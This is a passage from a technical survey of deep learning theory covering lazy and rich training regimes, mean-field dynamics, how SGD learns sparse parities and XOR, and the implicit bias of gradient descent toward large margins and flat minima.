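At the start of training, the N terms in the output have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √N. The changes during training do not cancel, because gradient descent moves every unit in the direction that reduces the error. With 10,000 units and the sum scaled by 1/√N, each weight needs to move by only about 0.01, so the features barely change and the linear expansion holds. This is called the lazy regime. With the sum scaled by 1/N, each weight has to move by about 1, which is as large as its starting value, so the features change and the network is in the rich regime.

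Width is only one way to make a network lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that almost any differentiable model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α. Scaling a network's output by 1/√N instead of 1/N makes it √N times larger, so widening a network with the 1/√N scaling has the same effect as raising α.

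Simon and colleagues reproduced one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments, in which a student network with 200 ReLU units is trained to match a teacher with three, on two-dimensional inputs. They multiplied the student's averaged output by α. At α = 0.1, the student's weights grew substantially and their directions clustered around those of the three teacher units. At α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved, so the student's hidden units did not come to resemble the teacher's. A network can also start out lazy and become rich late in training. This is one proposed explanation of grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect.

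The difference affects how well a network generalises. Chizat and colleagues trained 50-unit student networks on 1,000 examples from a three-unit teacher network, using 100-dimensional inputs. Test loss rose as they increased the size of the starting weights, until it levelled off at exactly the linearised model's loss. They also recorded the best test loss during each run, to check that training for too long had not caused the rise. When they varied the width instead, students with the 1/√N factor generalised poorly as width increased, while those with the 1/N factor kept a test loss close to zero.

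Chizat and colleagues found that a wide VGG-11 convolutional network reached 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. This comparison exaggerates how much lazy training reduces accuracy, because the lazy network had not finished fitting its training set, on which its accuracy was only 61.0%. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%.

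The gap is smaller still if we linearise a network that has already learned useful features. Wei and colleagues computed the tangent kernel of a residual network at its ImageNet-trained weights. On CIFAR-100, kernel regression had 19.0% test error, compared with 15.9% after further training of the whole network. But the kernel's features came from the training on ImageNet, which the lazy theory does not explain.

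The fixed kernel of a network with random starting weights can need far too many examples. If the network is wide and fully connected, its tangent kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all directions in input space alike. In the parity task, each of d inputs is +1 or −1, and the network must tell whether the number of +1s is odd. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that, for odd d and n < 2^(d−1) examples, the test error of any such kernel is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 31 inputs, lowering the error to a quarter takes more than 500 million examples. Full parity might be just as hard for rich networks. There is clearer evidence in their favour for targets that depend on only a few directions in input space, where Simon and colleagues report several proofs that rich networks need fewer examples than kernels.

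### Units as a distribution

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a 2026 review, treats the lazy and rich limits as complementary and calls the rich limit the mean-field regime. The 1/N factor makes the output an average over units. We can picture each unit as a point whose D coordinates are its weights, and the network as a cloud of N points. As N grows, the cloud approaches a smooth density ρ, and training moves the density.

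Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived its equation of motion. At a constant learning rate, and with a suitable choice of time unit, it is

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫U(θ, θ′)ρ(θ′)dθ′.

V(θ) is low if the output of a unit with weights θ agrees with the labels, and U(θ, θ′) is high if two units give similar outputs. Each unit moves downhill on Ψ, towards weights that help predict the labels and away from weights that duplicate what other units do. The units affect one another only through the density, so we no longer have to follow each one.

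The equation is exact in the limit and a good approximation when N is much larger than D and the step size is much smaller than 1/D. Mei and colleagues tested it by training a network of 800 units to separate two 40-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. Because the data look the same from every direction, they only had to calculate how the lengths of the units' weight vectors change. Histograms of these lengths during SGD closely matched the calculated curves.

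The equation does not contain N, so once a network has many more units than each unit has weights, adding units should leave its test error about the same. This would explain why extra units do no harm, but not why test error kept falling with width in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments. Like Goldt and colleagues' analysis, the derivation assumes that SGD never uses an example twice.

The main difficulty with the mean-field equation is solving it. Mei and colleagues call this "far from being an easy task", and they describe their own examples as unrealistic. Photographs lack the symmetry that reduced the Gaussian problem to one dimension. We can calculate the test error of kernel regression from the data with a formula, but for the mean-field equation we usually have to simulate the density, which is not much easier than training the network.

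### Learning one component at a time

We can solve the training dynamics of some rich networks exactly if we remove the ReLUs. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, the product of two weight matrices and the input. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weight matrices multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved these dynamics for inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

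They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, with strength s. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the modes do not interact. Each has an input weight a and an output weight b, and the network has learned the mode when ab = s. If a and b start out equal, the product u = ab follows

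du/dt = 2u(s − u), which gives u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value and the learning rate sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because u multiplies the right-hand side.

Suppose there are two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001:

| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
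| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

At t = 2 the network has learned 98% of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one. The loss drops once for each mode, with a plateau in between. A single-layer linear network would learn both modes at the same rate and have 86% of each by t = 2. The second layer therefore causes the network to learn the strong mode first, even though adding that layer does not enlarge the set of functions the network can represent.

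If the weak mode is noise, stopping training at t = 2 filters most of it out. If training continues and the hidden layer is large enough, the two-layer network ends at the same function as the single-layer one. For these inputs, the two-layer network therefore has no lasting advantage on new data, though we can use the solution to work out when it learns each component.

The formula also approximates linear networks that start from small random weights. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves for a network with smooth nonlinear units on one task, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to feature learning in ReLU networks by building a model from linear modules.

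### Finite width, finite steps and many layers

*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) cites several studies in which finite-width networks deviated considerably from the infinite-width kernel, so the close match at 20 units was probably a favourable case. It calculates corrections in powers of 1/N, using diagrams from particle physics to keep track of the terms. The kernel is constant during training at infinite width, but the corrections let it change, which restores some feature learning. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) instead describes one unit in the average field of all the others. At one particular scaling with width, its equations become linear as the width goes to infinity, giving the kernel limit again.

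The rich limit needs corrections too. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that the usual derivation lets the width grow while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. That works for wide convolutional networks on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but it is too optimistic when there is a lot of data relative to model size. With 1,000 units per layer and batches of 100, the number of examples seen equals the width after ten steps. The paper works out what happens when the ratio of examples to width stays finite, but only for linear networks.

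The small-step assumption matters little in the lazy regime. After k steps of size η, the error in a component with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^k instead of e^(−ηλk), and training still ends at the same function as long as ηλ is below 2 for the largest eigenvalue. In the rich regime, a larger step can change the features and therefore the final function.

*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the standard mean-field scaling breaks down in deep networks, where signals or gradients vanish. Other rules for scaling with width, such as the maximal update parametrisation, avoid this. For residual networks, the paper derives equations for how features change as both width and depth go to infinity, provided that each layer's contribution shrinks as one over the square root of the depth.

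Theorists can also scale each layer's contribution by one over the depth, instead of one over its square root. According to Simon and colleagues, the signal then changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with the square root it changes randomly. The two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

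## For which tasks can we prove that SGD learns the right features?

The equations for the rich regime are usually too hard to solve, so theorists look for tasks simple enough to let them follow SGD directly. Most of them choose a target that ignores almost all of the input. A multi-index target has the form

f(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x),

where x has d coordinates and k is small, perhaps 2 or 3 when d is 1,000. With k = 1 it is a single-index target. For such a target, "learning the right features" has a precise meaning: the hidden units' weight vectors turn towards the directions u₁, …, u_k, which training has to find from the examples.

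Sparse parity is the standard hard case. Each of the d inputs is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. For d = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant inputs, and since each label rules out about half of the wrong sets, 20 examples usually identify the right one. Finding it efficiently is harder, because correlations don't reveal when a guess is partly right. The product of two of the three relevant inputs has zero correlation with the label, just like the product of two irrelevant inputs. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that any method that uses the data only through noisy averages therefore needs on the order of d^k steps. This limit applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients, but not to Gaussian elimination, which solves noiseless parities quickly by treating them as linear equations.

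### Reading the answer off the first gradient

SGD can still do much better than try out weights at random, because its very first gradient contains a trace of the answer. Take a single ReLU unit with every weight equal to 1, and use the loss −y·f(x), which near zero output has the same gradient as the usual losses, up to a constant. The average gradient for weight i is

−E[y · xᵢ · on(x)],

where on(x) is 1 if the inputs add up to more than zero and 0 otherwise.

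The label y is a product of k inputs, and xᵢ² = 1, so multiplying y by xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 inputs if input i is relevant and k + 1 if it is irrelevant. The gradient on weight i therefore measures how strongly this product correlates with on(x), a majority vote among the inputs. For a product of j inputs, where j is odd, that correlation is about d^(−j/2). If k is even, k − 1 and k + 1 are both odd, so the gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2) on a relevant weight and d^(−(k+1)/2) on an irrelevant one.

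With d = 101 and k = 2, these gradients are 0.040 for the relevant weights and 0.0004 for the others. SGD estimates them from a batch of n examples, with a sampling error of about 0.7/√n. A batch of 10,000 reduces this error to 0.007, so the two relevant weights stand out by more than five standard errors. In general, the number of examples needed is about d^(k−1), the inverse square of the useful gradient, times a logarithmic factor. The logarithmic factor arises because there are d weights to compare. With four relevant inputs, the useful gradient falls to 0.0004, and distinguishing the relevant weights equally well takes 98 million examples.

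Barak and colleagues used this calculation to prove that, for even k, SGD on a whole two-layer ReLU network learns the parity with a number of hidden units that depends on k but not on d. The proof requires batches somewhat larger than d^k, which are large enough for a single step to reveal the relevant inputs. It also requires starting weights of exactly +1 or −1, because the size of the gradients is known when each unit starts as a majority vote but is hard to bound for other weightings.

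Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that the starting weights determine whether gradient descent learns the full parity, an extreme case in which all d inputs are relevant. If a unit's starting weights are all ±1, its weighted sum w·x gives the number of inputs that differ in sign from their weights. Whether that number is even or odd determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. The random hidden layer therefore already contains the answer, and gradient descent reaches perfect accuracy in a number of steps polynomial in d. With Gaussian starting weights, the weighted sum no longer carries this information. They proved that noisy gradient descent on the loss −y·f(x) then does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

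### Progress beneath a flat loss curve

In practice, SGD learns sparse parities in more settings than the theorem covers. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations, including ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 units, on parities with two to four relevant inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. They also varied the loss, the initial weight distribution and the batch size, down to a single example. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy at one or more of the four learning rates they tried.

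In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, then climbed quickly to 100%. The experiments contradict the idea that SGD finds the right inputs by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, yet none of a million runs succeeded early. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different batches took about the same time. Beyond some width, extra units hardly shortened training, although they should have if each unit were searching independently.

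Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily throughout the plateau in accuracy.

They also analysed a simplified network in which we can see how steady growth produces a sudden jump. It splits the inputs into k blocks, each containing one relevant input, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1), because its gradient is the product of the other relevant weights, while the irrelevant weights stay at 1. For k = 3 this gives w(t) = 1/(1 − t), in units where the weight becomes infinite at t = 1. With 100 inputs per block:

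| Time | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 50.7% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

Two thirds of the way through, each relevant weight has tripled, but 99 others still outweigh it in the block's sum. With larger blocks, the plateau takes up an even greater share of the time. If we tracked only the loss, we would miss most of what happens here.

### Staircases and leaps

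A parity is hard because it offers nothing to learn before the whole. Other targets have intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare these two, in which z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three unknown inputs out of d:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃ and h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. For a network that learns its features, h₂ is far easier. The term z₁ gives a large gradient from the start, so some units acquire a large weight on z₁ and switch on and off with it. The gradient that the term z₁z₂ puts on the weight for z₂ is the correlation between z₁ and the unit's on/off state. That correlation is about 1/√d at first, but it no longer shrinks with d once the unit has a large weight on z₁. Once units respond to z₂ as well, the third term gives a large gradient in the same way.

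A target has the merged-staircase property if we can order its terms so that each one adds at most one new variable to those already seen. The sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has this property because the single variables come first, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two variables at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved that the property is necessary for a two-layer network in the mean-field regime to learn the target from a number of examples proportional to d, using each example once. It is also sufficient except for targets whose coefficients have special symmetries, which a random choice of coefficients avoids with probability one. The sufficiency proof trains the layers one after the other and uses smooth units instead of ReLUs.

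The leap L of a target generalises the staircase property. It is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. A staircase has leap 1, a product of k variables has leap k, and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ has leap 2. *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024) reports that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjectured in 2023 that SGD needs about d^(L−1) examples, or about d if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. They gave an algorithm that learns from this many examples, but it trains layer by layer and relies on knowing which coordinate axes the target uses.

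For Gaussian inputs and a single hidden direction, the information exponent plays the same role. We write g as a sum of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. The information exponent ℓ is the lowest degree above zero in the sum. A random unit starts with an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction, and the gradient that increases this overlap is proportional to the overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1. The gradient is therefore about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2), as in the parity calculation, and SGD needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples. When d = 1,000, SGD needs about a million examples to learn z³ − 3z and a few thousand to learn z² − 1. Glasgow points out that some results that match this count exactly train only one unit.

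### Using an example twice

These counts assume that SGD uses each example only once, but people usually reuse examples when they train networks. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that repeating a batch can overcome the limits set by the information exponent and the leap.

We can see why from two consecutive steps on the same example. If the output is still near zero, the first step moves a unit's weights by an amount proportional to y·x. When the same x is used again, the unit's weighted sum has shifted by an amount proportional to y·|x|². Since |x|² is about d, even a small learning rate makes this shift noticeable. The second gradient therefore depends nonlinearly on the label and can contain terms in y² as well as y. For the target y = z³ − 3z, y is uncorrelated with z² − 1, but y² is correlated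 with it. The effective information exponent therefore falls from 3 to 2, and the number of examples needed falls from about d² to about d.

This trick doesn't help with parities. Their label y is always +1 or −1, so y² = 1 and any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of y. Reusing data can therefore make targets with real-valued outputs much easier to learn, but parities, the hardest classification task in this family, stay as hard as before.

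### XOR with ordinary training

The most complete result concerns XOR, the parity of two of the d inputs. Glasgow proved that ordinary minibatch SGD on an ordinary two-layer ReLU network learns it using d examples times a power of log d. Kernel methods need about d² examples. Earlier proofs with similar sample counts relied on a changed architecture, an infinitely wide network, or an algorithm that was given the right coordinate system.

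The label is y = −x₁x₂, and the other d − 2 inputs are irrelevant. In the plane of x₁ and x₂, the data sit at four corners. The corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label +1, and the other two have label −1. Four units are enough to represent the answer:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₁x₂.

So the right features are the four directions towards the corners. Each unit should point at a corner whose label has the same sign as the unit's output weight.

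Glasgow's network starts with small random input weights and random signs for the output weights. SGD trains both layers at once on the logistic loss, which is standard for classification. Each step uses a fresh batch of slightly more than d examples. The proof divides training into two phases.

In the signal-finding phase, the network's output is close to zero, so each unit moves almost independently of the others. Only about 1/√d of its weight vector points towards the corners it should detect. To find the gradient on this part, Glasgow pairs each input with a copy in which x₁ and x₂ have both changed sign. The two have the same label, and their contributions cancel unless the unit is on for one and off for the other. That happens with a probability proportional to the unit's weight along the corner's direction, so the signal grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth.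 The rate in the proof is about 0.4 per unit of time (steps multiplied by learning rate). For d = 10,000, the signal typically starts at 1/100 of the weight vector's length, and at a learning rate of 0.01 it takes about 1,150 steps to grow a hundredfold. The part of the weights that points at the wrong corners shrinks at the same rate.

The difficult step is to show that the units' influence on one another doesn't spoil this. The error from ignoring that influence is far larger than the signal's gradient when taken over all d coordinates, but the same pairing argument shows that it is much smaller in the two coordinates that matter. The mean-field equation from the previous section doesn't help here, because it approximates SGD only for a fixed length of time, while the signal needs a time that grows with log d.

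By the end of this phase, at least a tenth of the units point strongly towards each corner. In the signal-heavy phase that follows, the network's output depends almost entirely on x₁ and x₂. Units with a strong signal now grow faster than the rest, because a larger output weight speeds up the growth of the input weights, and vice versa. The logistic loss also has its steepest gradient at the corner where the network is least confident, so the weakest of the four groups grows fastest and the groups even out. The proof depends on training both layers together, because units without a signal might grow about as fast as the others if SGD trained only the first layer. Theorists usually train the layers separately to make their proofs easier.

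This result comes close to an account of training as the first section defined it, because it derives both the features and a low test loss from what exists before training. But it covers only one target function, and only training that never reuses an example. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes, because it bounds the loss by an unspecified power of 1/log d, and the natural logarithm of d is only about 14 when d is a million.

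The corners also leave a gap between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) removes this gap by drawing all inputs from a Gaussian distribution and labelling them by the sign of −x₁x₂, so that some examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Individual units then grow at different rates, so the proof tracks the total strength of four blocks of units, one for each direction, rather than each unit separately. The number of examples is again d times a power of log d, and the trained network almost certainly classifies correctly any point a fixed distance from the boundary. However, the average loss falls only as 1/√(log log d) because of the points near the boundary.

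In Braun and Imaizumi's experiments, how well the network learned depended on the set-up. It still learned the XOR boundary when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, although its units moved in a less orderly way. Flipping 5% of the labels significantly reduced its test performance. With a sinusoidal boundary instead of XOR, the network found only a linear approximation and stopped improving.

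### What the data allow and what training finds

All these results concern targets with few hidden directions. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much any method could learn from the data when the target is itself a wide network. The target network, or teacher, has width proportional to d and random weights, and the inputs are Gaussian. The student has the same architecture and is given the distribution of the teacher's weights. It averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting each by its probability given the data, so no method can have a lower expected squared error.

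Learning the teacher's individual units takes on the order of d² examples, about as many as the teacher has weights. Below a critical multiple of d², the optimal student learns only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, and none of its units resembles any one teacher unit. Above that threshold, student units begin to specialise, each aligning with one teacher unit, starting with the teacher units that have the largest output weights. In deeper networks, the first layer specialises before the second, and learning a deeper teacher takes more data.

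Barbier and colleagues state that they make no theoretical claims about how networks learn during training. Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous. They conjecture that their formula is exact for some types of unit. For ReLUs it may be an approximation, though it matches simulations closely.

In comparison runs, training algorithms often fell short of the optimum. When all the teacher's output weights were equal, Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, quickly reached a plateau. For ReLU networks, the error on this plateau was twice that of the optimal quadratic approximation, and the number of steps needed to escape grew exponentially with d. Adam did not recover the teacher's units in a realistic time, although the data contained enough information to determine them. For Gaussian output weights, the experiments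 did not settle whether specialising is hard.

One of these experiments may also help explain why extra units can help. With 200 inputs, 160,000 examples and a teacher of 100 ReLU units, a 100-unit student stayed at twice the error of the quadratic approximation. A 500-unit student reached about 1.2 times that error, which is what we would expect from averaging five independent 100-unit students. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the wide network in effect contains five such students. If so, width lowers the test error here by averaging out mistakes, without finding better features.

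### The assumptions behind the proofs

Nearly all the theorems in this section share a few assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian or independent ±1 values. This turns the gradient into a correlation that theorists can calculate. For photographs there is no such formula.
- The target depends on a few directions, and the theorist knows its form in advance, even though the algorithm has to find the directions.
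- SGD uses each example once, which sidesteps the puzzle of networks that fit their training set exactly.
- Many proofs alter the training itself. They train one layer at a time, take a single huge first step, or choose special starting weights. Glasgow, and Braun and Imaizumi, mostly avoid this, but only for XOR.

Some such assumptions are unavoidable, because training a ReLU network is hard in the worst case. Goel, Klivans and colleagues proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) that finding the weights with the lowest squared training error is NP-hard even for a single unit. No efficient algorithm can do this for every data set unless P = NP, which is unresolved.

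Some more precise lower bounds on the running time have lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, or a stronger version of it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One affected result comes from Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2022). *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* proved that if the hypothesis holds, brute-force training methods are close to optimal as the input dimension grows. The proof is still valid, but it no longer rules out faster methods. The NP-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis, and neither does the d^k bound for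 parities, which is a theorem about methods that use only noisy averages of the data.

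## Which of the many networks that fit the data does gradient descent choose?

For parities and XOR, theorists know the target function and can check whether SGD finds it. For other data, they ask which of the networks that fit the training set gradient descent returns, and whether it minimises some quantity that, when small, also keeps the test error low. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to favour some fits over others even though the loss does not. The main candidates for the minimised quantity are the size of the weights and the sharpness of the loss around them.

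### Linear models

For a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent converges to the fit closest to its starting weights, as in the lazy regime. If it starts from zero, that is the fit with the smallest norm. Suppose a model w·x has one training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Gradient descent from zero converges to w = (1, 2), which has norm 2.24, while (5, 0) also fits but has norm 5.

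The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) for labels y = ±1, never reaches zero. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by lengthening the weight vector w, but the predicted labels depend only on its direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Zhao notes that maximum margin plays the same role here that minimum norm plays in regression.

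This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^(−m), where m = y w·x. An example with m = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with m = 20. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still move the weights, so the weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin classifier.

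Convergence is very slow. For almost every data set, the distance to the final direction shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, while the loss falls a thousandfold. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why a classifier can keep improving long after its training error has reached zero. They also note that the result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias.

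For linear classifiers, standard bounds guarantee low test error when the margin is wide, as Vardi explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). The starting weights of these classifiers don't affect the limit of gradient descent. That can't be true of networks in general, because Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 lost almost 29 points of test accuracy when it started from weights trained on random labels.

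### What the margin theorem guarantees for ReLU networks

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. The same holds for a two-layer network with biases on its hidden units, if we scale those biases too. Scaling up the weights therefore raises the margin y·f(x) of every correctly classified example without changing any prediction. To compare networks fairly, we use the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights.

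Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that at some point the training loss becomes low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The weights grow without limit, and any direction they approach is that of a KKT point (short for Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) of this problem:

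minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The solution of this problem is the network with the largest normalised margin. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be even a local optimum, just as a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum.

Training can get stuck at a network with a smaller margin than is possible. Suppose two examples with label +1 lie at (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96), both at distance 1 from the origin and about 106° apart. The network has two hidden units with positive output weights, each pointing at a different example. Each unit is off for the other example, so its gradient is always a multiple of its own example and it never turns. Giving both examples a margin of 1 requires |a|‖w‖ = 1 for each unit, or 2 in total. A single unit pointing midway between the examples needs only 1.67 to give them the same margin.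 The two-unit network therefore ends with a normalised margin a sixth smaller than the largest possible one.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) avoids such traps by starting with infinitely many units that point in every direction. In the example, the two training points pull on the midway unit with a combined strength of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while a unit aimed at one point is pulled with strength 1. A unit's growth rate is proportional to this pull, so the midway unit outgrows the others exponentially. Chizat and Bach proved that if training converges in direction, the limit is the classifier with the largest possible margin. It is an open question whether training does converge, and they have no estimate of how long it takes. The proof also requires smooth units, such as the square of a ReLU, though their experiments suggest that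 ordinary ReLU networks behave similarly.

Their result does help to explain generalisation when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. In that case, adding irrelevant inputs doesn't shrink the largest margin or worsen the resulting bound on test error. Training only the output layer gives a kernel classifier, for which no such guarantee is known.

Both theorems describe the limit of training, and practical training stops long before that. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data, and still rising. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to 0.0012 and the training loss below 10^−800. A second problem is that, for networks, getting from margins to test error relies on bounds like those Nagarajan and Kolter tested, which can grow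 with more data while the test error falls.

### The smallest-weight curve through three points

For a network with one input, we can work out what small weights mean for the function. We can measure the size of the weights by ½Σ(aᵢ² + wᵢ²), leaving out the biases. Rescaling a unit changes its contribution to this sum but not the function, and the contribution is smallest, at |aᵢwᵢ|, when |aᵢ| = |wᵢ|. This is also the amount by which the unit changes the slope of the graph at its kink, so keeping the weights small keeps the total change of slope small.

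Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the lowest cost of representing a function f, with as many units as needed, is exactly

max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|).

The integral is the total change in slope. The other term matters for functions such as f(x) = x, which has no kinks but still needs two units. For this function, the formula gives 2.

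Take the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Any curve through them climbs by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so somewhere in between its slope is at least 1. Somewhere between x = 1 and x = 2 its slope is at most −1. The total change of slope is therefore at least 2, and the tent-shaped function

1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

achieves exactly that. For comparison, we can add the spike from the first section, with k = 100. The new curve passes through the same three points, but it rises to 50.5 at x = 1.5 and costs 398.

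Several curves can fit the data with the same minimum penalty. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), a curve with a flat top between x = 1 and x = 2 and a curve with a peak of 1.5 in the middle both have a penalty of 2. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units, and the two networks reached the minimum penalty with different functions.

On a bounded interval, the cost can also depend on the slopes and intercepts of the individual pieces, according to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026). *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the formula to several inputs by replacing the total change of slope with a more abstract integral of high-order derivatives.

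Savarese and colleagues also added a small weight penalty to the loss. Plain gradient descent has no such penalty and can produce a different curve. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that gradient flow can return the smoothest cubic spline through the data. For the three points above, that spline equals 0.69 at x = 0.5, where the tent equals 0.5.

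### Why large steps rule out some solutions

Gradient flow ignores the step size, η, which matters in practice. In the lazy regime, training is stable only if ηλ is below 2, where λ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. The same limit applies near any minimum, with the curvature of the loss in place of λ. If η = 0.1, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.9 where the curvature is 19, and by −1.1 where it is 21. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, exceeds 2/η.

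This limit governs much of training. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 at various learning rates, computing each gradient from the whole training set. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above it. In this regime, which Cohen and colleagues called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

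A one-unit network shows why training doesn't simply diverge. Let f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), with the single example x = 1, y = 1. Any positive weights with aw = 1 fit it, and the sharpness there is a² + w². With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If we start at w = 5 and a = 0.202, the output is 1.01 and the sharpness is about 25. The error switches sign at every step and at first grows by about half each time, until it exceeds 4 after 16 steps. Then it shrinks, and the weights settle near w = 3.57 and a = 0.28, where the sharpness is about 12.8.

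Each step multiplies w² − a² by exactly 1 − η²e², where e is the error. Large errors therefore make the two weights more equal, which lowers the sharpness until the minimum is stable. In larger networks, oscillation lowers the sharpness in a similar way, but ordinary progress on the loss keeps raising it, so it hovers near 2/η. Nobody has explained this rise quantitatively for realistic networks, though theorists have proved that it occurs in deep linear ones.

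If we average over the oscillations, a smooth path remains. Suppose the weights oscillate along one direction with mean square size σ². Averaging the gradient over the oscillation then gives

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ²∇S(θ),

where S is the sharpness and σ² takes whatever value keeps S at 2/η. This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues worked out such equations, called central flows, for several training methods in 2025. Simon and colleagues report that they closely match the paths of realistic networks trained on the full data set at every step. The central flow describes the path that training takes, so we still need to find out what the sharpness penalty does to the function.

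### The same function can be sharp or flat

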